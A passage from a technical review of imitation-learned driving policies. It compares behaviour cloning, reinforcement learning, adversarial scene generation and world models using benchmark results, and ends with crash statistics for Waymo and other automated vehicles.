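| Behaviour cloning | Hardest 1% | 7.66% | 6.85% | 94% |
| Closed-loop imitation | All | 7.28% | 2.48% | 100% |
| Closed-loop imitation | Hardest 10% | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | All | 3.72% | 3.35% | 95% |
| Cloning with reinforcement learning | Hardest 10% | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Training only on the hardest 10 per cent of segments cut the clone's failures in the hardest scenes by 41 per cent, probably because those scenes had more weight in the loss. Segments as hard as the top 1 per cent made up a tenth of the smaller training set instead of a hundredth, so they had ten times the weight. The smaller set probably had fewer of these segments in total, with 40,000 out of 400,000, while the full set of 6.4 million should include about 64,000.

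A clone trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of the data had just 40,000 segments, or about 111 hours, to learn from. It failed more often in ordinary scenes than a clone trained on everything, and it did worse in the hardest scenes than a clone trained on the hardest 10 per cent. A driver in a difficult scene still has to steer, keep its speed and follow the lane, and a clone doesn't learn these skills well from a small set of emergencies.

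#### A rough separation of drift from missing examples

Lu and colleagues' results allow an estimate of how much drift, rather than missing examples, contributes to a clone's failures, though they did not set out to separate the two. Closed-loop imitation uses the same human recordings as cloning, but the policy drives in simulation during training and learns to reach the same situations, and take the same actions, as people do. It therefore practices driving from positions its own mistakes lead to. If it fails less often than a clone trained on the same segments, drift is a likely reason for the difference.

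With all the training data, closed-loop training cut failures by 43 per cent across all test segments but by only 25 per cent in the hardest 1 per cent. Changing which examples the clone saw cut failures by 16 per cent across all segments and by 41 per cent in the hardest 1 per cent. Drift therefore seems to matter more in ordinary driving than in dangerous scenes, where the supply and weight of relevant examples seem to matter more. This estimate is rough, because results varied by up to about a percentage point between runs. The two training methods also differ in other ways, such as the clone's having to choose among 217 combinations of steering and acceleration.

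#### What reinforcement learning added

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. Lu and colleagues added it to the cloning objective:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The first term is the total reward $R$ that the policy earns when it drives in simulation, with later rewards counting slightly less because $\gamma$ is below 1. The second term is ordinary cloning on the recordings $D$, weighted by $\lambda$. The reward is zero unless the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and it becomes more negative as the car gets closer. It penalises collisions themselves, which the cloning loss does not do.

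The combined method had a failure rate of 2.59 per cent, against 4.21 per cent for closed-loop imitation, which gives the reported 38 per cent reduction. The reduction is 55 per cent compared with a plain clone trained on the same hard segments, and 73 per cent compared with one trained on all segments. Across all segments, however, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than the combined method, though the difference was within the variation between runs.

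The combined policy also covered only 88 per cent of the distance that human drivers did. Part of its advantage may come from driving more slowly, which can avoid some collisions. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress let the car go considerably further without many more failures. Reinforcement learning alone did much worse. When trained on the hardest 10 per cent of scenes, it failed in 4.33 per cent of the hardest scenes and covered 71 per cent of the distance, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

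The types of failure fit this account of the reward. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method. Closed-loop imitation clipped something with the side of the car in 16 cases and left the road in 8, compared with 8 and 2 for the combined method. In one scene, closed-loop imitation hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined method left enough room. A method that only measures resemblance to human driving can score a slight collision almost the same as normal driving.

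#### Limits of the test

In 15 of the combined policy's 40 failures, a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car because the car had departed from the recording and the replayed vehicle couldn't react. This happened in only 6 of closed-loop imitation's failures. Some of these collisions would not happen in real traffic, so the test may understate the benefit of reinforcement learning. But a car that slows down unexpectedly can cause a rear-end collision on a real road too.

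The failure rates are not estimates of real crash rates. At an assumed 20 mph, a 10-second segment covers about 0.06 miles, so a failure rate of 4.35 per cent means one failure every 1.3 miles. The SHRP 2 volunteers had one crash of any kind every 24,000 miles. Ten seconds is also too short for slow drift to develop fully. Scenes are classed as hard if they would be difficult for a Waymo planner, whether or not people tend to crash there.

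### Closed-loop tests since 2025

*From Imitation to Optimization* compares cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which also learns only from recordings. Software gives each recorded moment a reward, here for following the route, keeping a safe distance and driving smoothly. The network then learns to predict the reward that will follow each action, with deliberately low estimates for actions missing from the recordings. Both policies used the same Transformer design and drove 1,000 unfamiliar scenes from Waymo's data.

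The clone succeeded in 17.3 per cent of scenes and collided in 31.1 per cent, while the policy trained by offline reinforcement learning succeeded in 54.4 per cent and collided in 4.1 per cent. In one example, the clone became unstable on a simple straight road. Recordings contain plenty of straight road, so drift explains that failure better than a lack of examples does. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the clone's results across all the scenes.

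The clone was also a weak baseline. Its error was noticeably higher on new recordings than on its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised the training data. Waymo's 2022 clone failed in only 4.35 per cent of segments of about the same length, although it drove different scenes and had far more training data. A better clone would probably have narrowed the gap. Improvements to the network alone had already cut the share of scenes in which the clone left the road from 32.1 to 0.7 per cent, but the share with collisions fell only from 45.8 to 31.1 per cent.

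In the CARLA study of September 2026, Kieto expanded the range of demonstrations in three stages. A policy trained on about seven minutes of manual driving could follow a road but crashed in roughly one run in ten. The second stage added hours of more varied driving. The third used the controlled mix of turns, and the resulting policy drove for hours on empty roads without a collision.

This progression fits the idea that coverage matters, but the comparison was not controlled, because the amount of data changed along with its variety. No surviving logs support the figures from the first stage. The runs included no other traffic, so they can't test for missing hazards.

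Kieto's observations provide some evidence on drift. Kieto saw the policy leave its lane or even the road and then steer back, though the training set contained no recordings made to teach recovery. But each recording started with the car up to 25 cm and 3 degrees out of position, so the policy had seen small corrections. It also received the position of the lane's centre from the simulator's map, which makes steering back much easier. Kieto proposed a direct test that starts the car up to 3 metres and 30 degrees off course, but has not yet run it.

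Larger models also fail in closed loop. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, tested Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained partly by reinforcement learning and writes a short explanation before planning a path. It drove for 10 seconds in each of 300 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The original model passed 252 scenes, and a version that adjusts how strongly the explanation affects the plan passed 262. Each scene was run only once per model, so the difference suggests but does not prove that the adjustment helps.

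The improved version had at-fault collisions in 7 scenes, so at least 31 of its 38 failures involved leaving the road. These failures look more like drift than missed hazards, though Seo and Joa did not check this by restarting the failed scenes from the recorded position. The model also made a new plan only every 2.5 seconds, which gave errors more time to grow.

### Near-human scores on ordinary scenes

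NAVSIM, a benchmark made from real recordings, gives each four-second driving plan a combined score for at-fault collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, comfort and progress. On ordinary scenes, human driving scores 94.8, the planner in *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores 94.2, and the planner in *WTR-Drive* (2026) scores 94.66.

The planners' totals are close to the human total partly because higher progress scores offset lower safety scores. People score 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 87.5 for progress, while *WTR-Drive* reports 99.21 and 92.33. If a plan that causes a collision scores zero for safety, 99.21 means about one collision in 127 four-second plans, or one in roughly eight minutes of driving. This isn't a crash rate, because a real car would revise its plan several times in four seconds, but the planners are still further from human safety than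 the totals suggest.

A newer version of NAVSIM has a set of hard scenes and a second stage that starts the car away from the recorded path, with artificial camera images to match. Sun and colleagues report a score of 48.6 on this set, while the planner in *WTR-Drive* scores 88.24 on ordinary scenes under almost the same rules. Harder scenes and displaced starts both lower the total, so it can't be used to separate the effect of missing examples from that of drift. The scores for each stage are more useful. In the displaced stage, the design by Sun and colleagues still made more progress than an earlier planner but did worse on collisions.

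Sun and colleagues also tested their design in closed loop on 220 short CARLA routes, where it succeeded on 45 per cent. The scenes and scoring differ from NAVSIM's, but the result suggests that a policy with a nearly human score for short plans may still fail to complete a difficult drive.

### Long-tail scenes and the rater feedback score

Waymo's WOD-E2E, the dataset of rare scenes from its driving logs, uses human judgement to score plans. For each test scene, Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to find the moment when a decision became necessary. The raters then chose three different five-second paths from a model's proposals and scored each from 0 to 10. They took off two points for a safety, legal or reaction-time problem and one for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

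The rater feedback score measures how close a policy's plan comes to these paths after three and five seconds. For a path rated $s$, the plan earns:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\;0)}$$

Here $m$ is the sideways or lengthwise miss divided by the allowed miss in that direction, whichever ratio is larger. The plan's score is the highest it earns against any of the three paths, averaged over the two times, with a minimum of 4. Five seconds ahead at 25 mph or more, the allowed miss is 1.8 metres sideways and 7.2 metres lengthwise. A plan 1.8 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores 10, and one 2.5 metres to the side scores about 4.

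The score is a better measure of whether a plan is sensible than of whether it would cause a collision. If the best path stops behind a queue, a plan that stops seven metres further on can still get full marks, even if that point is inside the last car. A fatal plan and a merely odd one both get the minimum score of 4. If 31 per cent of plans scored 4 and the rest scored 10, the average would still be 8.1.

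Xu and colleagues also found that closeness to the recorded path is only loosely related to the rater score. Some entries scored poorly despite staying close to the recordings, while others strayed further and scored well. Several responses can be good in an unusual scene, but the usual cloning loss rewards only the recorded one.

According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboards open. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* explains that the leaderboards rank entries by their average score across 11 types of scene. The table lists selected published results on the hidden test scenes.

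| System | Training signal besides recorded driving | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory (2025) | None reported | 7.54 |
| AutoVLA (2025) | Reward for closeness to the recorded path | 7.56 |
| UniPlan (2025) | None reported | 7.78 |
| Poutine (2025) | Reward based on rater scores | 7.99 |
| DriveMA-4B (2026) | Reinforcement learning | 8.08 |
| GGDriver (2026) | Ranking of plans learned from rater scores | 8.11 |
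| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted (2026) | Reinforcement learning and rater scores | 8.14 |

Seo and Joa report the highest of these scores, 8.135, for the adjusted Alpamayo, but it leads GGDriver by only 0.025. GGDriver generates candidate paths purely by imitation, but it chooses among them with a network trained to predict rater scores, so people's judgements of plans also influence its choice, although Sun and colleagues describe it as pure imitation. The same label covers other entries with scores up to 8.04, and some of these may also use more than recorded driving.

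Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the final test, citing Poutine and AutoVLA as evidence. But the two systems also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole gap in their performance.

Scores fall on the most unusual scenes. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.06 overall for its smaller model but 7.25 on scenes that Waymo picked for their difficulty. Among the ordinary categories, GGDriver scored highest in construction zones (8.77) and lower with pedestrians (8.10) and cyclists (7.85).

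WOD-E2E can't measure drift, because every plan starts from the recorded car's position. Low scores must therefore come from missing examples, bad examples or a fault in the network. Rater scores can partly expose bad examples, since a policy gains nothing by copying a response that raters consider poor. Identifying missing examples would require a search of the training data, which the published results don't include.

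Even datasets built around difficult events contain mostly simple driving. Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues (2026) found in *TaCarla* that going straight and following the route were over-represented in all three datasets they compared, including two made for demanding CARLA scenarios. A policy can therefore train on many rare scenes but relatively few unusual actions.

### Whether models act on their stated reasoning

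Some developers now have driving models write out what they intend to do before planning a path, hoping that general knowledge will make up for missing training examples. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests this with KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 scenes recorded over two years. The scenes include road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

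In one scene, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed, so it would slow down and steer slightly left. It then produced a path that went straight on at the same speed. For the ten models tested, the path contradicted at least one stated action in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes.

Wagner and colleagues tested whether the models' stated actions were better than the paths they produced. They used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the actions into paths, then scored both sets of paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A safe path that ignored the route instruction scored 4. Using the converted path improved the average score for eight of the ten models. When AutoVLA's stated actions disagreed with its own path and the two scores differed, the converted path scored higher 86 per cent of the time. Missing training examples don't fully explain such failures,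 because the model could describe a suitable response but didn't produce the matching path.

Part of the improvement may be simply because some of the weaker models copied the car's past path as its future one, and almost any reasonable path would beat that. The two Alpamayo models, which planned best, did worse when they followed their stated actions. The conversion also loses detail, since even the expert's actions scored only 5.93 after it.

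Wagner and colleagues then removed the written reasoning from four models. The scores hardly changed, and three of them rose slightly. The average for Alpamayo 2, the best planner, rose from 5.06 to 5.10. Its paths therefore seem to depend mostly on what it learned to do directly from the images, much as a cloned policy's do. Like WOD-E2E, the test starts every plan from a recorded position, so drift can't have caused any of these failures.

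## What can be added to ordinary demonstrations, and does it help?

Engineers have tried to fill the gaps in ordinary recordings by adding deliberate mistakes, more examples of difficult scenes, crashes and practice in simulators. Which of these helps depends on how a policy is failing. For example, practice steering back to the middle of the lane reduces drift, but it doesn't teach a policy what to do when a pedestrian steps into the road.

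### Deliberate mistakes

ALVINN learned to recover from steering errors because software shifted its camera images sideways. NVIDIA used a similar method in 2016 for DAVE-2, a network that steered a car on public roads. Its engineers paired views from off-centre positions with steering that would bring the car back. ChauffeurNet, a planner that Waymo described in 2018, learned from altered paths. Qu, Huang and colleagues explain in *SAFER* (2026) that this approach perturbs recorded trajectories and trains the policy to recover. Software might move the car half a metre towards the kerb, then draw a smooth path back to the driver's route.

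These examples are easy to produce and deal directly with drift, but someone has to decide which mistakes to add. Du (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, notes that engineers generally rely on experience to design them. Du instead lets the policy drive the first few steps of a recorded scene, then trains it to return to the path the human took. As in DAgger, the policy learns from its own mistakes, but nobody has to label them.

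The human driver's path is a good target only while the policy is still close to it. If the policy reaches a junction two seconds later than the driver did, following the recorded route could take it in front of a car that arrived after the driver had safely crossed.

Qu and colleagues also add timing mistakes. In the CARLA simulator, their software sometimes keeps the throttle on when the driving program would brake for a hazard, but only if the program could still stop in time afterwards. In other cases it holds the brake on after a traffic light has turned green. The program labels every moment with the action it would have taken, so a recording of late braking includes the correct response. Video of a distracted driver has no such labels, so cloning it teaches the delay. Labelled mistakes can therefore help with bad examples as well as drift.

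The quality of the labels depends on the program that supplies them. Qu and colleagues used an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which had 1,669 collisions in 278 hours of undisturbed simulated driving, or one every ten minutes. At an assumed 12 km/h, the average speed in their later tests, that is about 50 collisions per 100 km. A policy cloned from the agent's labels had 48 per 100 km in those tests. The comparison is rough because traffic differed between the two sets of drives, but it suggests that the clone was about as safe as its teacher and that more labels from the same teacher would not have made it much safer.

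### Extra weight for hard scenes

In Lu and colleagues' tests at Waymo, training a clone on the hardest tenth of the data made it safer in hard scenes, but training on only the hardest hundredth made its ordinary driving worse. Engineers who want to oversample hard scenes therefore need a way to choose them and a limit on how much to oversample.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, combine common selection rules into one score for the value of a scene $s$:

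$$V(s) = w_r R(s) + w_u U(s \mid \theta) + w_d D(s \mid \mathcal{D}_{train})$$

$R$ measures physical danger, $U$ measures how uncertain the current network $\theta$ is about the scene, and $D$ measures how much the scene differs from the training data. The three $w$ terms set their relative importance. The score must be recalculated during training because a scene is less useful once the network handles it well.

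The formula summarises existing practice, and the survey reports no experiment to support particular weights. The uncertainty term can also miss dangerous scenes, because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong action. If nearly every signalling car in the recordings left the lane, a policy may hold its speed behind the next one with high confidence. The uncertainty term would give that scene a low score, so the danger term would have to pick it out.

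Qu and colleagues analysed 21,287 simulated collisions and found that only 2,896, or 14 per cent, involved a pedestrian. They then added about 180 hours of driving, some of it with scripted pedestrians stepping into the car's path, and retrained their full planner. Over the same distance, the retrained planner hit pedestrians about 38 per cent less often and other vehicles about 22 per cent less often than before.

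This is reasonable evidence that filling a known gap helps. But the training set also grew by 29 per cent, so part of the improvement may come from having more data. The retrained planner also drove more hesitantly and became stuck in 11.0 per cent of drives, up from 6.6 per cent.

### Why a crash cannot simply be imitated

A clone trained on crash recordings would learn to repeat actions that failed to prevent a crash. The recordings contain no successful alternative for it to learn instead, even though they seem to be the most direct source of missing examples.

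Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, solved this by training a planner on scores instead of recorded actions. Their method, SafeFusion, works in four steps:

1. Software samples 700,000 four-second paths from ordinary driving and groups similar ones, which produces a fixed menu of realistic manoeuvres.
2. A simulator tries every path on the menu in every training scene. It scores each one for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.
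3. The network learns to predict these scores from the positions of the road users and the map.
4. In use, the planner follows the path with the best predicted scores.

The manoeuvres the car can choose from still depend on human driving, but the simulator determines which one is right, so a recorded driver's late response does no harm.

Wang and colleagues had no real crash recordings, so they generated crashes. They wrote descriptions of other vehicles hitting a normally driven car from various directions, and a language model and a traffic generator turned these into scenes. Of 53,510 generated scenes, 2,268 contained a collision between vehicles that were keeping to their lanes. In 1,902 of those, at least one of the candidate paths would have avoided the collision. The team used 1,702 for training and 200 for testing.

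The table compares three versions of the planner. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Crash scenes, total score | Crash scenes, avoiding at-fault collisions | Ordinary scenes, total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and simulated scores | 0.266 | 0.480 | 0.831 |
| Simulated scores only | 0.336 | 0.530 | 0.833 |
| Simulated scores, with crash scenes added | 0.415 | 0.625 | 0.832 |

Nearly half of the 0.149 rise in total score in crash scenes came from removing imitation, before the planner was trained on any crash data. A planner trained purely by imitation scored only 0.147 in those scenes. Its comfort score was 0.995, so it drove smoothly but still crashed. SafeFusion's comfort score was 0.175, which is acceptable if the alternative is a crash.

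The proportion of crash data also mattered. Adding one batch of crash scenes for every ten ordinary batches did not make ordinary driving worse. With one for every five, the total score on ordinary scenes fell to 0.802, mainly because the car made less progress, and performance in crash scenes did not improve.

SafeFusion addresses missing and bad examples, but its experiments provide little evidence about drift or leaving the road, because the car in every generated crash was driving normally when another vehicle hit it. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react. Training and test crashes came from the same generator, so the planner may have learned patterns specific to that generator.

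Wang and colleagues tested the new planner on real driving scenes in which the original planner had failed, and the total score rose from 0.264 to 0.400. Selecting scenes this way favors the new planner, because even a different planner no better than the original would probably have scored higher on them.

### Adversaries that resemble real crashes

Another way to create dangerous scenes is to change what one vehicle, called the adversary, does in an ordinary recording. An adversary that simply steers at the car being trained will cause many collisions, but few real drivers behave like that.

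Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RCG*, used surveillance footage of real crashes to choose more believable adversaries. They kept 144 scenes from about 1,000 videos after discarding unavoidable crashes and poor footage. They used vision software to estimate how 385 road users had moved, then labelled each manoeuvre safe, neutral or unsafe according to how it affected the danger. In 83 of the 117 unsafe manoeuvres, the road user neither braked nor swerved, a failure that is easy to overlook when designing an adversary to attack.

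The team trained a network to give similar representations to similar kinds of safe or unsafe driving behaviour. They trained it first on a large set of ordinary Waymo recordings and then on the crash scenes. For each new training scene, a separate model generated 32 paths for the adversary. The software kept the six that came closest to the car being trained, then chose the one most like known unsafe behaviour.

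Stoler and colleagues applied this selection to two existing methods, CAT and SEAL, and used the resulting scenes to train driving agents in simulation. The table shows the results averaged over seven sets of test scenes.

| Training scenes | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash-based selection | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
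| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash-based selection | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Both original methods reduced crashes, but their agents left the road more often than agents trained without an adversary. One likely reason is that cars trained against an overly aggressive opponent learn to swerve too far. Crash-based selection barely changed crash rates and improved success mainly by reducing road departures. Stoler and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 9.2 per cent, or about three or four percentage points.

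The real crashes seem to have helped. Without them, the SEAL version succeeded in only 38.4 per cent of tests, slightly less than SEAL alone. Results varied by several points between training runs, so this is weak evidence at best. The agents also drove poorly, and even the best version completed only 55.5 per cent of ordinary scenes.

### Realistic frequencies in testing and training

A simulator that produces believable crashes may still produce them far too often or too rarely. Suppose a policy crashes in one of every 1,000 sharp cut-ins and nowhere else. If real drivers meet a sharp cut-in every 1,000 miles, the policy will crash about once per million miles. In a simulator with a sharp cut-in every ten miles, it will crash about once per 10,000 miles. Testers can correct for the difference only if they know how common sharp cut-ins are on real roads.

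For training, the higher frequency is mostly an advantage. The policy gets 100 times as much practice with cut-ins, and the right response to one doesn't depend on how often they happen. Realistic frequencies do matter if the policy can't tell dangerous and harmless scenes apart, because the right response then depends on how likely each one is, as in the earlier example of braking for pedestrians at the kerb.

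Yan and colleagues built NeuralNDE, a model of a Michigan roundabout, to produce frequencies realistic enough for testing. Its crash rate matches the real one partly because the researchers adjusted how often the model lets a predicted collision happen. They set this probability separately for each type of crash, which also partly explains why the model's mix of crash types matches police records.

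Yan and colleagues also compared the severity of crashes and the narrow gaps between vehicles in near misses, and the simulated and real data agreed well on both. This agreement is more informative than the match in crash rates and types, because the simulation was adjusted to fit those directly.

Correct frequencies in one place don't carry over to another. The roundabout has about 195 crashes per million miles, roughly 100 times the US average for reported crashes, because the figure covers only the short distance vehicles travel through a busy junction. Yan and colleagues suggest building larger networks by modelling each complicated junction separately and joining these models with simpler ones. They tested this on an intersection and a roundabout, but the "real" traffic came from another simulator. They also warn that people may drive differently around an automated car.

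### Reinforcement learning against an adversary

Reinforcement learning can train a policy on dangerous scenes without a record of the right response, because the policy learns from rewards. It also addresses drift, because the policy trains in the situations its own actions produce.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method that trains a driving policy against an adversary that loses whatever the driver gains. As the driver improves, the adversary looks for new weaknesses, so training keeps going beyond the scenes the driver has already mastered.

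The adversary also has to remain plausible. A model of ordinary traffic gives each possible path $Y$ in scene $X$ a probability, and the ideal adversary adjusts it:

$$P_{adv}(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{prior}(Y \mid X)\,e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau}$$

$J$ is the total reward that the driving policy $\pi$ would earn if the adversary took path $Y$. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths. Suppose ordinary traffic keeps to its lane 90 per cent of the time and cuts in 10 per cent of the time. If the policy would earn 2 when the traffic keeps to its lane and 0 when it cuts in, and $\tau$ is 1, the adversary would cut in 45 per cent of the time. With a very small $\tau$, it would almost always cut in. In the experiments, very small values made the policy worse, probably because the attacks overwhelmed it early in training.

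The paper averages results over six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five kinds of test scene. Agents trained with ADV-0 crashed in 24.0 per cent of scenes, compared with 32.0 per cent for agents trained on unmodified recordings. When the test traffic was unmodified, the rates were 15.9 and 20.9 per cent, so the benefit wasn't limited to artificial attacks. Because both groups learned by reinforcement, the difference comes from the scenes they practised on.

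The researchers then applied the method to two planners, PlanTF and SMART, that had originally learned by imitation. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent, and SMART's fell from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent. Both still crashed more often than the agents trained by reinforcement from the start. The researchers attribute this to cloned planners struggling to recover from unfamiliar positions and reacting late because they commit to a path before planning again. The researchers did not test the two causes separately.

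### Learning what failures lead to

Qu and colleagues' planner uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the car takes a given series of actions. Every tenth of a second, the planner uses this model to simulate the next 1.6 seconds for 135 possible series of actions, refines the best ones, and carries out the first action of the plan it chooses. A world model trained only on competent driving would be unreliable here, because its training data would contain few examples of what follows a mistake.

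The team provided that experience by recording 13 partly trained agents driving badly in simulation. These agents produced 28,629 of the 30,566 collisions in the original dataset. Part of the network learned from the collisions to estimate the risk of each plan. The researchers trained this part so that harder braking would never raise the estimate. That rule is useful for most hazards, but it does not account for the risk of being hit from behind.

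The table shows how the system performed on 76 simulated routes as the team added each component. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 0.647 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| World model added, no collision risk | 0.620 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
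| Collision risk added | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Further learning from its own driving | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Extra pedestrian scenes, then retraining | 0.801 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

Looking ahead did not make the car safer until the planner also took collision risk into account. SafeFusion points to the same lesson, since both systems use crashes to judge possible actions instead of copying the crashing driver. The final version also had less than half its teacher's approximate collision rate per 100 km. It could do better than the teacher because it learned from the results of actions as well as from the teacher's choices.

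The design may matter less than the data. Qu and colleagues trained DreamerV3, an existing world-model method, on the same recordings without the teacher's labels. It scored 0.82, not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and had only 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 km. DreamerV3 still had some help from the teacher, because it reused the part of the teacher's network that interprets the scene. But the result suggests that a large supply of recorded failures can be useful even if nobody labels the correct response.

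In a second simulator, the full system faced vehicles placed to cause a collision. It crashed in 31.4 per cent of those scenes, only slightly less than the 33.7 per cent that an earlier study reported for a cloned policy. It drove much further than the cloned policy before each scene ended, so it crashed about 40 per cent less often per unit of distance. CurricuVLM, a method that builds training scenes around the current policy's weaknesses, crashed in the fewest scenes, at 25.1 per cent.

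### Can a simulator contain what causes crashes?

All of these methods depend on a simulator at some stage, and the simulator may leave out the behaviour that makes real roads dangerous. Real crashes often begin with a driver who is looking at a phone, has fallen asleep or wrongly expects a turning car to clear the lane. Yan and colleagues reported in 2023 that simulators such as those of Waymo, Tesla, NVIDIA and Cruise concentrated on accurate vehicles, images and sensors, while the other road users either replayed recorded movements or followed oversimplified rules.

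Learned traffic has a similar weakness. In ADV-0's formula, a path with zero probability in the model of ordinary traffic also has zero probability for the ideal adversary, however dangerous it would be. The adversaries in *RCG* also come from a predictor trained on ordinary driving, so real crashes only influence which of the proposed paths the software selects. Self-play, in which copies of one policy control every car, needs no human recordings, but its traffic will contain no distracted or sleepy drivers unless engineers add something like them.

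ADV-0 comes with a theorem about performance in real traffic, but it doesn't settle the matter. The proof assumes that real traffic stays close to the model of ordinary traffic. It then guarantees the reward earned against the adversary minus a deduction:

$$\frac{\gamma V_{max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}]}$$

$V_{max}$ is the largest possible total reward, $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the adversary departs from ordinary traffic. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the deduction exceeds the largest possible reward once the average $D_{KL}$ is above about 0.00005. An adversary different enough to be useful would almost certainly be above that threshold, so the theorem would guarantee nothing of practical value.

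The best reply is that a policy needs to handle the movement of other vehicles, whatever caused it. A car drifting over the centre line looks much the same whether its driver is asleep or reading a message. A simulator can therefore leave out the driver's state of mind as long as it produces the drift.

The ADV-0 experiments provide some evidence that practice against invented behaviour helps with dangerous movements that real road users have made. The researchers searched real Waymo recordings for dangerous or unusual scenes and tested the agents on them without further training. When the surrounding traffic could react, agents trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63 per cent of these scenes, compared with 90 per cent for agents trained on unmodified recordings. Their average minimum time to collision was 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.59. The tests took place in a simulator, so they don't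 show how much of the improvement would carry over to real roads.

Experience in one place may also fail to transfer to another. When Qu and colleagues let their planner learn from its own driving, its score improved in the simulated towns where it practised, but not in the two towns that supplied no training data. Those two towns had the same simulated physics and kinds of traffic as the others, and a real city would differ from the practice towns much more.

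The reply is also weaker when the problem is noticing a hazard. In these experiments, SafeFusion and Qu and colleagues' planner received the positions of nearby road users directly from the data or the simulator, and *RCG*'s agents used simulated laser measurements. The ADV-0 paper lists camera input as a challenge for future work. Recognition errors were the largest class of driver error in the US causation survey, and an automated car can also miss a dark-clothed pedestrian or mistake a stopped lorry for part of the background. A planner that always receives every road user's correct position isn't trained to handle those failures.

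## What do the crashes of automated vehicles show?

Automated vehicles on public roads have to detect hazards themselves, in traffic that no engineer designed, so their crashes can reveal failures that simulator tests don't. But a crash is evidence about learning by imitation only if the driving that led to it was learned that way.

### How far Tesla and Waymo rely on demonstrations

Tesla's *Article 39* document describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving from selected clips. Tesla may also use other training signals or fixed rules, so the system may not rely on imitation alone. Outsiders have few ways to check. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised in April 2026 and sealed its safety review at the company's request. "Supervised" means that a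 person must watch the road and be ready to take over.

Waymo's researchers have published planners that learn from human driving, including ChauffeurNet and the mix of cloning and reinforcement learning that Lu and colleagues tested, but these papers don't establish what runs in the company's taxis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of a software fault, is more direct evidence. The account mentions a method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from blocking buses. A system with such features does more than copy a driver's actions, although some of its parts may still learn from demonstrations.

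### Why other drivers hit early test cars from behind

Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reviewed 256 crash reports filed between 2014 and 2020 by companies testing automated cars in California. Other drivers ran into the back of automated cars 17.2 times per million miles (95 per cent interval 14.2 to 20.7). The rate was 3.6 (3.0 to 4.3) for the human drivers in SHRP 2, weighted by age to match US licence holders. Most of the automated-car crashes happened at low speed and did little damage.

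Much of the gap came from where the companies tested. The human drivers in SHRP 2 had a rate of 6.6 in urban areas and 7.6 (6.1 to 9.4) in business and industrial areas. Waymo, which tested mostly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4 (7.5 to 14.0), and its interval overlaps the one for business and industrial areas. Cruise, which tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6. Goodall could not rule out that the city's dense traffic explained Cruise's rate, because SHRP 2 may contain little driving in comparable places.

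Other drivers hit stopped automated cars 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 times for cars with human drivers in business areas. For moving cars, the rates were 8.4 and 6.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Goodall concludes that if the automated cars' behaviour contributed, the problem was more likely where and when they stopped than how hard they braked. One suggested explanation is that they came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right on a red light. Many people roll through in both situations, and a car trained to imitate ordinary drivers probably would too. If this explanation is correct, some of these crashes happened because the cars did not drive like people.

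### Crash types in driverless service

Waymo's latest comparison covers the company's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It uses the human benchmark for city streets described earlier, which Waymo weights towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table shows crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. The intervals, calculated from Waymo's counts, treat the benchmark as exact.

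| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
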